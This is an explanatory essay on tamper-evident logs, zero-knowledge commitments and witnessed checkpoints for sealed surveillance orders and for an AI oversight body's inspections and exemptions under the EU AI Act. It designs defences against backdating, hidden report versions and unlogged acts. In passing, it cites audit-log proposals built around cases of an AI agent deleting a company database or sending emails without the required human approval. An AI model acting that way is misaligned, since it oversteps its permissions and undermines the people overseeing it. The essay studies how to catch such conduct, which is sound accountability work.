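The agency has to show that its request matches the judge's order while both stay secret. It does this with a zero-knowledge argument, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

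MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *zkLedger* gives a non-mathematical example of a zero-knowledge proof. Alice has two balls of different colours, and Bob, who is colour-blind, thinks they are the same. Bob puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of being right twenty times in a row. Bob becomes convinced that the colours differ but never learns what they are.

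For each of AUDIT's arguments, the agency posts a short string that anyone can check at any time, without any back-and-forth with the agency. Frankle and colleagues built and tested three kinds of argument on a 16-core computer, using messages of up to 1,232 bytes.

| What the argument shows | Size of the key needed to check it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The poster knows what is in a commitment | 10.6 KB | A few milliseconds |
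| Two commitments have the same content | 20.8 KB | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment has the same content as one of 100 others | 1.0 MB | 40 milliseconds |
| A commitment has the same content as one of 1,000 others | 10.2 MB | 338 milliseconds |

The poster must give an argument that it knows the content, so an agency cannot post a meaningless string that it could never open. The judge commits to the email address in her order, and the agency commits to the address in its request. The agency then proves that the two addresses are equal, which shows that the request matches the order. For this proof, the agency needs the random value the judge used in her commitment, so she includes it in the sealed order.

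When the agency proves that its address matches the one in an order, it also shows which order it is relying on, and so which judge approved the surveillance and when. If that reveals too much, the agency can instead prove that its address matches one in some order from the past month, without saying which order.

Each argument is 287 bytes. Producing one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, which hardly matters when the paperwork for an order takes hours or days. A full set of the keys for producing arguments takes up about 1 GB at the largest message size.

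Creating the keys requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs of false statements. Frankle and colleagues therefore suggest that the Supreme Court and other institutions create the keys together. The keys are safe as long as at least one participant follows the procedure and destroys its part of the secret.

Frankle and colleagues tested only arguments that two contents are equal. A company would have to prove that a mailbox full of messages contains only what the order allows, which is harder.

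### Counting orders that nobody may see

Smith also wanted national statistics, but judges may not want to reveal their own figures, even to other courts. Secure multiparty computation lets them calculate a total without showing anyone else their individual numbers.

Suppose Judge A has issued seven orders to Google and Judge B has issued four. Each judge splits her number into three random-looking shares whose sum ends in that number written as two digits (07 or 04), and sends one share to each of three appeal courts. Each court adds the shares it receives and keeps only the last two digits of the total.

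| | Court 1 | Court 2 | Court 3 | Last two digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A's shares | 52 | 81 | 74 | 07 |
| Judge B's shares | 13 | 60 | 31 | 04 |
| Each court's total | 65 | 41 | 05 | 11 |

The courts then publish their totals, which add up to 11 orders. Court 1 has seen only 52 and 13, so it learns nothing about either judge. AUDIT uses the twelve regional appeal courts in the same way, with larger numbers, so all twelve would have to collude to discover one judge's figure.

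The courts can also count the judges who issued more than ten orders to Google, though comparing hidden numbers takes longer than adding them. When all the judges shared the calculation equally, computing a total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. When twelve courts did the work, computing a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds once the shares had arrived. For comparisons, the twelve courts could handle nearly 250 judges in about the time the other method needed for 35, and the largest tests took tens of minutes.

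There are about 900 federal judges, so AUDIT could easily produce totals for all of them, and probably a few comparisons, once or twice a year. These tests used random data and ran every participant on a single computer, so they left out the delays and breakdowns of a real network of courthouses. But a judge only has to send twelve messages and can then go offline.

The calculation can't correct a wrong number. If a judge forgets to count three orders, the national total will be three too low.

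### When a seal expires

AUDIT helps people find forgotten seals. The log shows an expiry date beside each commitment, so anyone can list the orders with expired seals and unopened commitments. A newspaper could then ask the judge for each document. In Houston, by contrast, someone would first have had to discover that a sealed order existed.

If the judge opens the commitment, the newspaper can check that it has received the original order. She can also refuse, perhaps because the investigation is ongoing, and nothing in AUDIT forces her to open it. MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* says that a refusal would become known. That might shame a careless court, but it would have less effect where courts habitually extend secrecy. Smith reports that judges routinely grant further delays in notifying wiretap targets of the surveillance.

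### When the log and the facts differ

Frankle and colleagues assume that courts will follow the rules, although a judge may forget to unseal an order and court staff may be curious about other courts. They assume that agencies and companies may cheat. Some members of the public may be criminals looking for signs that they are under surveillance, so the public can read the log but not write to it.

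Frankle and colleagues say that even under these assumptions, no technology can by itself make the entries in a log match what happened. An agency could log a request for one email account and send the company a request for another. An honest company would notice and could tell the judge. If the company failed to log its reply, an honest agency could report that.

If the agency and the company agree to cheat, they can leave the exchange out of the log or post a false but consistent version of it. Frankle and colleagues then rely on the trial, where the judge should ask whether the evidence has matching entries in the log.

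Many targets never face a trial. Smith describes a lawsuit in which the government had to list the prosecutions that followed phone-tracking orders obtained without probable cause, the usual standard for a search warrant. It listed 255 prosecutions over about seven years, during which judges issued thousands of such orders. Smith infers that the government tracked far more law-abiding people than criminals. For most of those people, no judge would ever compare the evidence with the log.

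AUDIT also depends on judges to log their own orders honestly. That assumption would be harder to accept for a body that records its own inspections of AI developers and the exemptions it grants them.

### Putting an enforcer in the middle

*SAMPL* (Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2019) doubts that agencies and companies would police each other. Companies may fear retaliation if they report an agency, and either side may forget to post. The paper also objects that AUDIT's arguments prove only that an agency or company knows what the order contains, not that it complied. This second objection is too harsh, since AUDIT can show that a request names the same account as an order. But it is fair about the company's side, where AUDIT tested little and the risk is that the company hands over too much data.

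In SAMPL, every request and reply passes through an independent enforcer, such as the inspector general who already investigates the FBI. The enforcer checks that the agency requests only the account and dates in the order, and that the company sends nothing more. It has to do this without reading the emails or learning whose they are.

To make that possible, each user must encrypt her messages with a key that she shares with the company. The company arranges the hashes of each batch of encrypted messages in a tree like those certificate logs use, and the user signs the root hash under a pseudonym. If a judge later orders surveillance, the company sends the enforcer the encrypted messages from the relevant dates with their inclusion proofs. The enforcer checks the dates, proofs and signatures, and confirms that the pseudonym belongs to the account in the order. It then passes the messages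 to the agency, which gets the decryption key directly from the company.

Panwar and colleagues tested this on four desktop computers with randomly generated mail. For 30 users over 50 days, the main cryptographic checks on the company's reply took just under ten seconds in total. That is fast enough, but the demands on users are a harder problem. All of them would have to manage keys and sign batches of their own mail, because the company doesn't know who will come under investigation.

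SAMPL can catch an agency that asks for too much through the enforcer, but not one that bypasses the enforcer. Panwar and colleagues assume that the agency and the company don't communicate directly, but admit that such communication is hard to prevent if both are willing. They cite a Justice Department report describing how company employees gave the FBI phone records in response to spoken requests and emails, without any legal process. The employees believed the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations. Such an exchange would leave no trace in either SAMPL or AUDIT.

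### When the rule is secret too

The public can at least read the statute behind Smith's sealed orders, but some American law is itself secret. A brief from the Scholars Strategy Network counts 124 provisions, passed over 36 years, that can reasonably be read as giving the force of law to 94 classified documents attached to defence and intelligence bills.

Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, propose a log for secret official acts. An official could prove that a hidden record obeys a hidden rule, and the public could check the proof without seeing the record or the rule. They say their scheme prevents backdating, hides the contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power, and can run on Ethereum, a public blockchain. In one variant, an official body must pay a fee that depends on the contents of the hidden record, such as a fee for breaking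 a regulation.

AUDIT compares a company's or agency's act with a particular court order, while Goldwasser and Park compare a record with a general rule. Goldwasser and Park's method might help judges as well as the public. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance meets in secret, and according to Frankle and colleagues, it has complained that it cannot independently check whether agencies obey its orders.

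A valid proof does not make the rule acceptable. If a secret rule allowed every search, an agency could prove that every search complied with it. Committing to the rule in advance would still stop officials from rewriting it to fit what they had done. But before relying on the proofs, the public would need someone it trusted, such as a court or a legislative committee, to read the rule.

### Has anyone adopted such a system?

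No court or agency appears to have adopted AUDIT, SAMPL or Goldwasser and Park's scheme. In 2018 Frankle's team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges, according to MIT News, and Smith hoped that court administrators would embrace the idea. No official explanation is known for why the idea went no further, but conditions in the courts suggest some of the difficulties.

AUDIT needs hundreds of judges to record their orders in the same way. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Judicial Secrecy* reports that each district court, and even each judge, can adopt its own sealing practice, with no common minimum. The study Smith used for his estimate found that districts did not even classify warrant applications consistently. David Ardia, whose research appeared on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), recommends clearer and more consistent rules. Without them, a missing entry might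 mean only that one court defined a sealed order differently from another.

Courts have also become warier of putting sealed material online. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* reports that after hackers broke into the federal courts' electronic filing system, a Virginia court that handles many national security cases ordered lawyers in July 2025 to file all sealed documents on paper. Other courts issued similar orders. Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* found that the orders had no uniform procedure for reviewing whether a paper document should stay sealed, so forgotten sealed documents could again accumulate in clerks' offices.

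A court that keeps its sealed documents on paper could still publish commitments to them. It would have to keep the exact digital file it hashed, because a new scan of the same page would produce a different hash. It could store the file and the random value on a computer with no network connection, so hackers who broke into the log would find only commitments. Administrators who had just lost confidence in one online system might still be reluctant to depend on another.

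Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* describes recent appeal rulings that require prosecutors to justify gag orders in detail and judges to make specific findings. In grand jury investigations, the filings that show whether they complied are likely to stay sealed. Publishing a commitment to each filing would keep its contents secret but prevent a prosecutor from supplying better reasons later and claiming that the judge had seen them at the time.

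## Dating an AI oversight body's inspections and exemptions

An AI oversight body could seal a document by publishing a cryptographic commitment to it, as a judge would under AUDIT. The contents of each log entry and the law's treatment of documents logged late would determine whether outsiders could catch a false date. The European Union's AI Act already gives public authorities the powers that such a log would need to cover.

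### Inspections and exemptions under the AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in its own country, can make an exception and allow a system onto the market before the assessment is complete. Baig and Kazmi's *Article 46* lists the permitted grounds as public security, human life and health, environmental protection, and key industrial and infrastructural assets. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46*, the authorisation lasts for a limited period while the provider finishes the assessment. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without authorisation and request it during or after use. Outside those cases, a provider that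 sold a system before it was authorised would benefit from a backdated authorisation.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that classify high-risk systems and set requirements for them. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation did not postpone Article 46, which has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But authorities will probably have little to exempt before December 2027, because the requirements that an assessment checks do not apply yet.

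The Omnibus also gave inspection powers to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. With some exceptions, the office supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office must publish its decision when it makes a company's commitments binding, finds a breach or closes a case without finding one. This duty does not cover inspections, but the office must inform the national authority before each one.

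The date of an inspection could decide a case. The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to act against it, and the Commission can specify what interrupts this period. If an inspection interrupted it, an office that had missed the deadline by a week could still bring its case by backdating an inspection report by ten days.

Some of the Act's records are already secret. Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) reproduces the rule that providers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them. The rule also covers systems that a provider has concluded are not high-risk. The Omnibus shortened the form for those systems but kept the duty to register. Registrations for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure non-public section. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can access it, according to the text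 of the article published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. The public therefore can't check whether someone has changed one of these registrations or added it late. The database also describes providers' systems, so it would not record the authorities' own inspections and exemptions.

### What current AI logging proposals record

Most of the tamper-evident AI logs proposed in 2026 record what AI systems do. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes logging each action of an AI agent, including the command it ran, the safety rules that applied, any human approval and the result. The log is meant to let investigators establish, for example, whether anyone approved an agent's deletion of a company's database. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes signed receipts from a program that allows or blocks requests to an AI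 system.

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, covers what an automated system decided, when, and from what inputs, but leaves approval workflows out of scope. The draft cites the AI Act's logging requirements for high-risk systems as a reason for urgency and gives 2 August 2026 as the date they become enforceable. The Omnibus has since moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

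Two other proposals come closer to recording the work of public bodies. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes that a public agency using AI to help score grant applications keep a signed and dated record of each submission, the model and scoring rules, and the resulting scores. An appeals board could then check that the agency had used the model it declared. But the record would cover only the AI's contribution to the final funding decision, which a human panel makes. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a ledger of the public's contributions to AI projects, such as incident reports and workshop comments, with links to the changes that followed.

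None of these proposals records the acts of a body that inspects or exempts AI developers. The design below is an untested sketch that combines existing parts: a log like those used for certificates, AUDIT's commitments, and witness signatures.

### What an entry would contain

An entry for an exemption could look like this:

```
case number:     2028-014
type of act:     exemption
commitment:      HASH(signed document || random value)
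unsealing date:  20 March 2033
signatures:      official in charge, records office
```

The body would number its cases consecutively so that outsiders could notice a missing number. Kamimura recommends sequence numbers for the same reason. Such numbering can't reveal an act that never received a number.

The commitment covers the document and the official's signature on it, so whoever opens the commitment can prove that the official approved the exemption. Without the random value, rivals could easily guess the contents if the body used a standard form and supervised only 20 companies.

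Saving the same text twice can produce two files with different hashes. Bicakci therefore records two hashes for each grant application, one of the original file and one of its readable text after software has removed metadata, comments and hidden layers. An oversight body could commit to both versions of a document so that readers could still check the wording if only a re-saved copy survived.

An exemption may contain trade secrets that should stay confidential after the unsealing date. If the body made one commitment to the whole document, it would have to open everything or nothing. It could instead commit to each section separately, using a new random value each time, and later open all but the confidential ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar method for agents' actions, encrypting each action with its own key so that an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand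 needs only three keys.

*SoK: Log Based Transparency Enhancing Technologies* (Hicks, 2023) distinguishes between removing sensitive information before it enters a log and removing it before release. An oversight body should remove it before release, so that the log still fixes the wording of the withheld sections. A court that ordered the body to produce those sections could then check that nobody had rewritten them.

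The signatures on the entry prevent the log operator from inventing acts in the body's name and the body from disowning a real one. One official can't log a document alone, because the records office must also sign.

The body should give the developer an exemption only after enough witnesses have signed a checkpoint that includes the entry. Beshane measured a similar but much shorter delay than the wait for these signatures. His program could return a receipt at once, or wait until the computer had saved the record to disk so that a crash would not erase it. Waiting raised the typical delay from about 0.14 to 16 milliseconds and cut requests per second from about 27,000 to 240. That slowdown would be a serious problem for a busy AI service, but not for an oversight body.

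### An exemption with a false date

A company starts selling an AI system on 5 March without a conformity assessment or an exemption. On 18 March the system contributes to an accident. On 20 March a friendly official signs an exemption and dates it 2 March.

The oversight body's log publishes a checkpoint every evening, and a checkpoint counts only if seven of ten witnesses have signed it.

| Date of checkpoint | Entries in the log |
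|---|---|
| 2 March | 212 |
| 19 March | 218 |
| 20 March | 219 |

An investigator asks the company to prove that its exemption is genuine.

1. The company opens the commitment and gives her an inclusion proof for entry 218 under the checkpoint of 20 March.
2. She gets the checkpoint of 19 March from a newspaper that monitors the log. It covers 218 entries, numbered from 0 to 217, so entry 218 came later.
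3. She uses a consistency proof to confirm that those 218 entries are unchanged in the log of 20 March.
4. She downloads the earlier entries and finds that none of them contains the same commitment.

The exemption therefore has no inclusion proof under any witnessed checkpoint before 20 March. To create one, the official would need seven witnesses to sign an earlier-dated checkpoint that included the exemption. Honest witnesses sign with the current time, so all seven would have to lie about the date. This is harder than creating a split view, which would take four dishonest witnesses under the same rules.

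The investigator has proved when the exemption entered the log, but not when the official signed it. He could say that he signed it on 2 March and left it in a drawer for 18 days. The law could make this excuse irrelevant by providing that an exemption takes effect only once it is logged, whatever date it carries. The investigator would then not have to prove that the official lied, just as a browser can reject an unlogged certificate without proof of bad intent.

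Such a rule would need an exception for the AI Act's urgent cases. If the police started using a system on 5 March and the authority approved it on 20 March, the document should give both dates. The log would then show that the approval came after use began, so nobody could later present it as prior permission.

Late logging can't invalidate an inspection in the same way, since the visit still took place and its findings may be true. The body could set a deadline, such as two working days after each visit, and treat any report logged after that as written on the day it entered the log. If an inspection did interrupt the five-year limit, the AI Office could not use a report first logged after the limit had passed.

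In this example, the investigator learned of the false date only when the company opened the document. If each entry also made the document's date public, monitors would notice the 18-day gap on the evening of 20 March. When the document was unsealed, readers could check that its date matched the date in the entry.

### Showing that a document is not older than it claims

The log shows that a document existed by a certain date, but the document could be much older. If an inspector wrote a report on Monday about a visit planned for Thursday, never made the visit, and logged the report on Friday, the entry would look normal.

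The report also needs to contain something that nobody could have known before Thursday, such as that day's checkpoint. If a document quotes a checkpoint that witnesses signed at time A, and the first checkpoint that includes the document has signatures from time B, then

```
A ≤ time the document was finished ≤ B
```

To prove the earliest date it could have been written, the document must quote the witnesses' dated signatures as well as the root hash. A root hash depends only on the entries, and the oversight body decides what goes into its own log. If it planned to add nothing before Thursday, it would know Thursday's root hash on Monday. It can't calculate the witnesses' signatures without their private keys, and an honest witness won't sign on Monday with Thursday's date. Quoting signatures from seven witnesses would establish the earliest date if at least one of them was honest. The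 body could also quote a checkpoint from a busy certificate log, whose root hash depends on certificates requested by thousands of strangers.

This dates the finished file but not the work that went into it. The inspector could write the text on Monday and paste in the checkpoint at home on Thursday. To date the inspection, she would need evidence from the developer's equipment that depended on the checkpoint.

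Remote attestation can provide some of this evidence. As Bicakci explains, a suitable processor can sign a statement of which software a computer has started, along with a challenge value chosen by the person asking. The challenge prevents the computer's owner from reusing an old statement. If the inspector used Thursday's witnessed checkpoint as the challenge, the signed statement could not date from Monday. It would still not prove that she had been in the building, because someone could have sent the challenge over a network.

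### Logging several versions and opening one

An official can prepare documents for different outcomes even when every date is correct. After visiting a developer on 2 March, an inspector might log two sealed reports, calling the developer's system safe in one and warning of a dangerous fault in the other. Both reports have valid proofs and genuine dates. If there is an accident, the body opens the second report and points out that it gave its warning in good time; otherwise, it opens the first.

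Each additional yes-or-no finding doubles the number of reports needed to cover every combination. Three findings require eight reports and ten require 1,024. Monitors would notice a thousand new entries in a small log but could easily overlook two or four.

The first remedy is to allow only one original entry per case. Because case numbers are public, monitors can check this without opening anything. If the inspector made a mistake, she would log a correction under the same number, and the original would remain in the log. Extensions and withdrawals of exemptions would follow the same rule.

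The inspector could evade the rule by opening a second case for the same visit, since the developer's name is sealed in both. The body must therefore unseal every entry on its scheduled date, including any that have become inconvenient. Readers would then find two contradictory reports about one visit.

The log cannot force the body to open an entry, so the independent archive that keeps copies of the body's documents should also receive the random values. It could then open each entry on the right date without the body's cooperation. It could also compare new reports with those it already held and question any contradiction within days.

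Before the body opens a sealed report early, the archive should have to confirm that it holds no other report on the same visit. Otherwise, after an accident in April, the body might immediately publish the report that warned of the fault and leave the other sealed for five years.

An official could also hide two versions of a document in a single file. Text in a hidden layer might be invisible when the archive opened the file but appear when someone changed the display settings. Both versions would have the same hash because they were in the same file. Committing separately to the readable text, as Bicakci's method allows, would establish which version counted.

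### Timestamps and blockchains

The simplest way to date a document is to use a trusted timestamp service, for which the internet standard is RFC 3161. The oversight body sends the service a hash of the document, and the service returns the hash with the current time and a signature. The service doesn't need to see the document, but anyone relying on the timestamp must trust the service to give the right time and protect its signing key. The public also receives no list of the timestamps the service has issued, so an official could obtain timestamps for ten versions of a report and show only one.

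Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta addressed the problem of trusting the service in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). In their linked timestamps, each certificate includes a hash that depends on the previous certificate, and each customer also learns who received the next one. To insert a backdated document, the service would have to contradict certificates that its customers already hold. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that a dishonest service could still prepare a long false chain and hope that nobody would follow it to the end.

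A verifiable log also links its records, but it publishes the whole list, and its witnesses provide dates that don't depend on the operator.

Blockchain anchoring relies on the computers that maintain a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues group an agent's actions into batches, compute a root hash for each batch and link the root hashes in a hash chain. Their program puts each new value in the hash chain on a blockchain, which records when it arrived. The 32-byte value reveals nothing about the actions. Recording one value would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum's main network at the prices they assumed, and about a fifth of a cent on a network built on top of Ethereum. An oversight body that anchored one checkpoint a day would pay about $2,500 a year on the first network or 84 cents on the second.

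| Method | Who vouches for the date | What backdating requires | Can outsiders count the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp | The timestamp service | The service's help or its signing key | No |
| Linked timestamps | The service and its other customers | A false chain that nobody follows to the end | Only by following the chain |
| Log with witnesses | The required number of witnesses | False dates from all of those witnesses | Yes |
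| Blockchain anchoring | The blockchain's network | A rewrite of the blockchain's history | Only if the log behind it is public |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether their system could detect a second, conflicting history of the same agent. It detected all ten such histories with anchoring and none without it. This is good evidence for keeping a record beyond the operator's control, but they did not test a timestamp service or any other alternative to a blockchain.

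They argue that anchoring suits organisations that have not agreed in advance on a neutral third party. Some agreement is still necessary, because readers must learn from another source which blockchain account is official. An operator could also delay anchoring a batch, so someone would have to watch for delays.

A national oversight body would gain little from a blockchain if the law already named its log and witnesses. An international body might gain more, since its member states may distrust witnesses in one another's countries. Kamimura suggests anchoring root hashes in a blockchain, a timestamp service or a certificate log. An oversight body could use one of these as well as its witnesses, since anchoring a daily checkpoint costs little.

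### What sealed entries reveal

Sealed entries hide the documents, but readers can still see when and how often the body acts. If only six companies are large enough for it to inspect, and it logs each inspection before the visit, all six can tell from a new entry that inspectors may be coming. The body could avoid this by logging the inspection when its staff arrive.

Exemptions are harder to disguise. If a sealed exemption appears on Tuesday and a company launches a new system on Wednesday, its competitors can guess whose exemption it is. A foreign government might infer from a sudden increase in exemptions that the authorities are rushing AI systems into use. The unsealing date can also reveal the type of case, for example if the body seals military cases for 25 years and all others for five. Even the rule of one original entry per case reveals information, because a grant followed by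 two extensions and a withdrawal suggests that a developer is in trouble.

The body could label every entry an "act" and give them all the same unsealing date. The public would then have to wait until that date to learn how many were exemptions and how many were inspections.

If the body added entries to the log only on Fridays, competitors could not use the log to tell which day it granted an exemption. But an official could also sign a document on Thursday and date it Monday without being detected from the log. With monthly batches, officials could misdate documents by almost a month.

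Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for computer logs. If an agent takes one action a second and the program anchors every ten actions, an intruder has about ten seconds to alter a record before it is anchored. Anchoring every 1,000 actions costs a hundredth as much but gives the intruder about 17 minutes. An oversight body would save almost nothing by anchoring less often, so it should choose longer batches only if it needs the secrecy.

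Dummy entries can hide the number of acts without making dates less exact. For instance, a body that averaged one act a day could add five sealed entries every evening, using dummies to make up the number. If its acts were independent, it would have more than five in a day only about once every four and a half years. In a crisis, however, its acts would come close together, and it would have to delay some of them or reveal that it was unusually busy.

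The extra storage would be negligible. Five entries a day make 1,825 a year, or about 365 KB at 200 bytes each. Checking the dummies would take much more work, because an official could hide a spare version of a report in one. The archive would have to receive the contents of every dummy and confirm that it was blank, and the body would have to open the dummies on the same schedule as real entries. In a typical year, about 1,460 of the 1,825 entries opened would be blank.

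Dummy entries would also hide inactivity, because the log would look the same whether the body had inspected five developers that day or none. The body could publish yearly totals of inspections and exemptions to show the public how much work it was doing, and the archive could check those totals against the documents it held.

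## Detecting inspections and exemptions that were never recorded

If an official signs an exemption and hands it to a company without logging it, every checkpoint, inclusion proof and cosignature from the log will still be valid.

### Four reasons a record may be missing

Suppose a journalist hears that inspectors visited an AI developer, or that the developer received an exemption, but finds no record of it in the oversight body's log. There are four possible explanations.

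| What happened | What evidence exists | Can proofs from the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The log operator signed a receipt for the entry but never added it | The receipt | Yes |
| The operator added the entry but shows some readers a version without it | Two conflicting signed checkpoints | Yes |
| The body acted but submitted nothing | Whatever the people involved kept | No |
| The body should have inspected the developer but never did | None, unless someone recorded that an inspection was due | No |

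Treitz and Künnemann call breaking the promise an omission attack and showing two versions of the log a partition attack. Both leave signed evidence against the operator, provided someone produces the receipt or compares the checkpoints.

The operator signs nothing false when the body fails to submit a record. If one body granted 219 exemptions and logged them all, and another granted 220 but logged only the same 219, their logs would be identical, and no calculation on a log could show which body produced it.

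*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) makes the same point about records of what AI agents do. The paper borrows a distinction from auditing standards between occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened, and completeness, meaning that the record includes every event. The log's proofs test neither property, so they can't detect a report of an inspection that never happened (a failure of occurrence) or an exemption that was never logged (a failure of completeness).

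### Who would refuse an unlogged exemption?

If an exemption has no legal force without an inclusion proof, an unlogged exemption is useless as soon as somebody asks for the proof. On the web, every major browser requires evidence of logging whenever it receives a new certificate. Nobody encounters exemptions that regularly, so the law would have to specify who checks them.

Courts are the easiest to enlist in checking that exemptions were logged. A developer accused of selling a system without an assessment would present its exemption as a defence, and the judge could ask for an inclusion proof from before the sale. But most exemptions will never come up in court.

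Customs officers could ask for the proof when a medical device containing AI arrives at a port, but they would never see a system that customers use over the internet. A cloud provider could refuse to host such a system, but a developer with its own data centres would not need one. Other states could bar its sale to their residents. They have good reason to check, since they would share the risk without having had a say in the exemption. But they would have no occasion to ask about a system that only the exempting state's police use.

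These outsiders will check more carefully if they are liable for mistakes. The American ban on TikTok shows how companies behave when they face liability. In 2024 Congress barred American companies from supporting the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Fines could reach $5,000 per user, or hundreds of billions of dollars. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban and to send companies letters saying they had not broken the law. Apple and Google returned TikTok to their app stores on 13 February, after receiving such letters. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) lists ten recipients, including Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and other providers of hosting or network services. Jacobin's *Big Tech Quietly Demanded Immunity for Working With TikTok* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft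 pressed for further assurances and got them.

The companies wanted a document, but they didn't need it to be public. Anthony Tan, a software engineer, requested copies of the letters on 19 February. His correspondence, *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166* (Tan, 2025), shows that on 26 March the department said it had located no such records, although newspapers had reported the letters weeks earlier. Tan and The New York Times sued, and the department released letters on 3 July, 140 days after TikTok's return to the app stores. Savage's *Trump Claims Sweeping Power to Nullify Laws, Letters on TikTok Ban Show* reports that neither the government nor the companies had published them. The President's order to send the letters was public, but outsiders didn't have the wording or the full list of recipients.

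If Congress had protected only companies with a logged exemption, the companies' lawyers would probably have insisted on logging. But the letters relied on a claim that the President could set the statute aside. Savage quoted legal scholars who disputed this, but a government that claims such a power could also set aside a logging rule.

### How many outsiders it takes

Suppose 20 outsiders, such as hosting companies, distributors and foreign authorities, must each see a developer's exemption before dealing with it. Each of them checks the inclusion proof with a probability of 0.05. The formula used earlier for Chrome's sampling gives the chance that at least one of them notices that the proof is missing:

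```
1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 0.64
```

With no outsider the exponent is zero, and so is the chance of detection.

| Outsiders who must see the exemption | Chance that each one checks and reports | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 40% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 45 | 5% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

The 2.5% row assumes that half of those who notice the missing proof say nothing because they want to keep the developer as a customer. The formula also assumes that the outsiders decide independently. If all 20 relied on the same law firm's opinion, the chance would be only 5%. Requiring one outsider to check every exemption would be safer than relying on one of many to check voluntarily. For exemptions under a product safety law, that outsider could be the office that registers products for sale.

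### Receipts for inspections

Withholding legal force doesn't work for inspections, but the developer was there and can hold evidence that the visit took place.

At the end of each visit, the inspector and the developer's representative could both sign a short receipt with the date, the site, the inspectors' names and a promise to log a report within two working days. If no report appears, the developer can publish the receipt. The promise makes the receipt work much like an SCT, except that the oversight body signs it rather than the log operator.

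The developer will want to use the receipt if the inspection went well and the body later denies having come, but after a bad inspection it would rather keep quiet. The law could therefore require both the inspector and the developer to send a copy of the receipt to the independent archive on the day of the visit. Either copy would alert the archive, so both would have to break the law to hide the visit. Letting a third person at the site, such as a staff representative, send a copy would also help.

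Receipts reveal only visits that took place. An inspector who accepts a bribe to stay away has nothing to sign.

### Giving each application a number

Consecutive case numbers can't reveal an exemption that was never given a number. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) describes the same limit in computer logs, where numbering can show that a message was lost in transit but not which events should have produced a message.

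The body can narrow this gap by assigning case numbers earlier. A developer would apply for an exemption through a website that immediately adds a sealed entry to the log and returns its case number. Each case would need a logged grant, refusal or withdrawal within, say, 60 days. Monitors could then list the overdue cases without knowing who had applied.

An official who wanted to secretly grant the request in case 2028-031 would have to either leave the case open, which monitors would notice, or log a false refusal. After a false refusal, the developer would be relying on a document that the official record contradicts, which few lawyers would advise.

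The method misses an exemption if the developer asks for it by telephone or an official offers it before anyone applies. It also detects few unrecorded inspections, because most inspections begin with a decision inside the oversight body.

### A schedule that shows missed inspections

For inspections, the body can log its plans. At the start of the year it would add an entry for each visit it intends to make:

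```
planned visit:  2028-V07
commitment:     HASH(developer || site || random value)
complete by:    30 June 2028
```

The developer's name stays sealed, but the deadline is public, so anyone can notice an omission that would otherwise have left no trace. If no report citing 2028-V07 has appeared by early July, the body has either skipped the visit or failed to log it. Monitors don't need to know which, because both break the rules.

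The schedule has weaknesses of its own:

- The body writes it. If the law requires a yearly visit to each of 20 developers, the body could plan only 15. When it opens the commitments at the end of the year, readers can compare the names with a list of developers from another source.
- The body could log an excuse for every missed deadline. The law could allow one postponement per visit and require the archive to see the reason.
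- An inspector could spend ten minutes in the lobby and file a report. The log would show that the body had met its deadline.
- Visits in response to a tip can't be on a schedule written in January, so the body could still drop one unnoticed.

A public schedule also reveals how many inspections the body plans, which it may have wanted to hide with dummy entries. If the body visits every developer exactly once a year, those already visited know they won't be visited again until January. Planning a few second visits under the same sealed format would remove that certainty.

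### Comparing the log with someone else's records

To test whether a log is complete, an auditor needs a second record of the same events, one that the audited body does not write. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. An auditor compares the mail gateway's record of deliveries with a separate server's record of approvals.

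One email went out with no approval recorded on the server. If the server's record for that period was complete, this one email contradicts the firm's claim of full compliance. Another email has no recorded approval either, but the firm has lost the server's records for that hour, so the auditor can't tell whether it was approved. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every email the gateway delivered with a prior approval.

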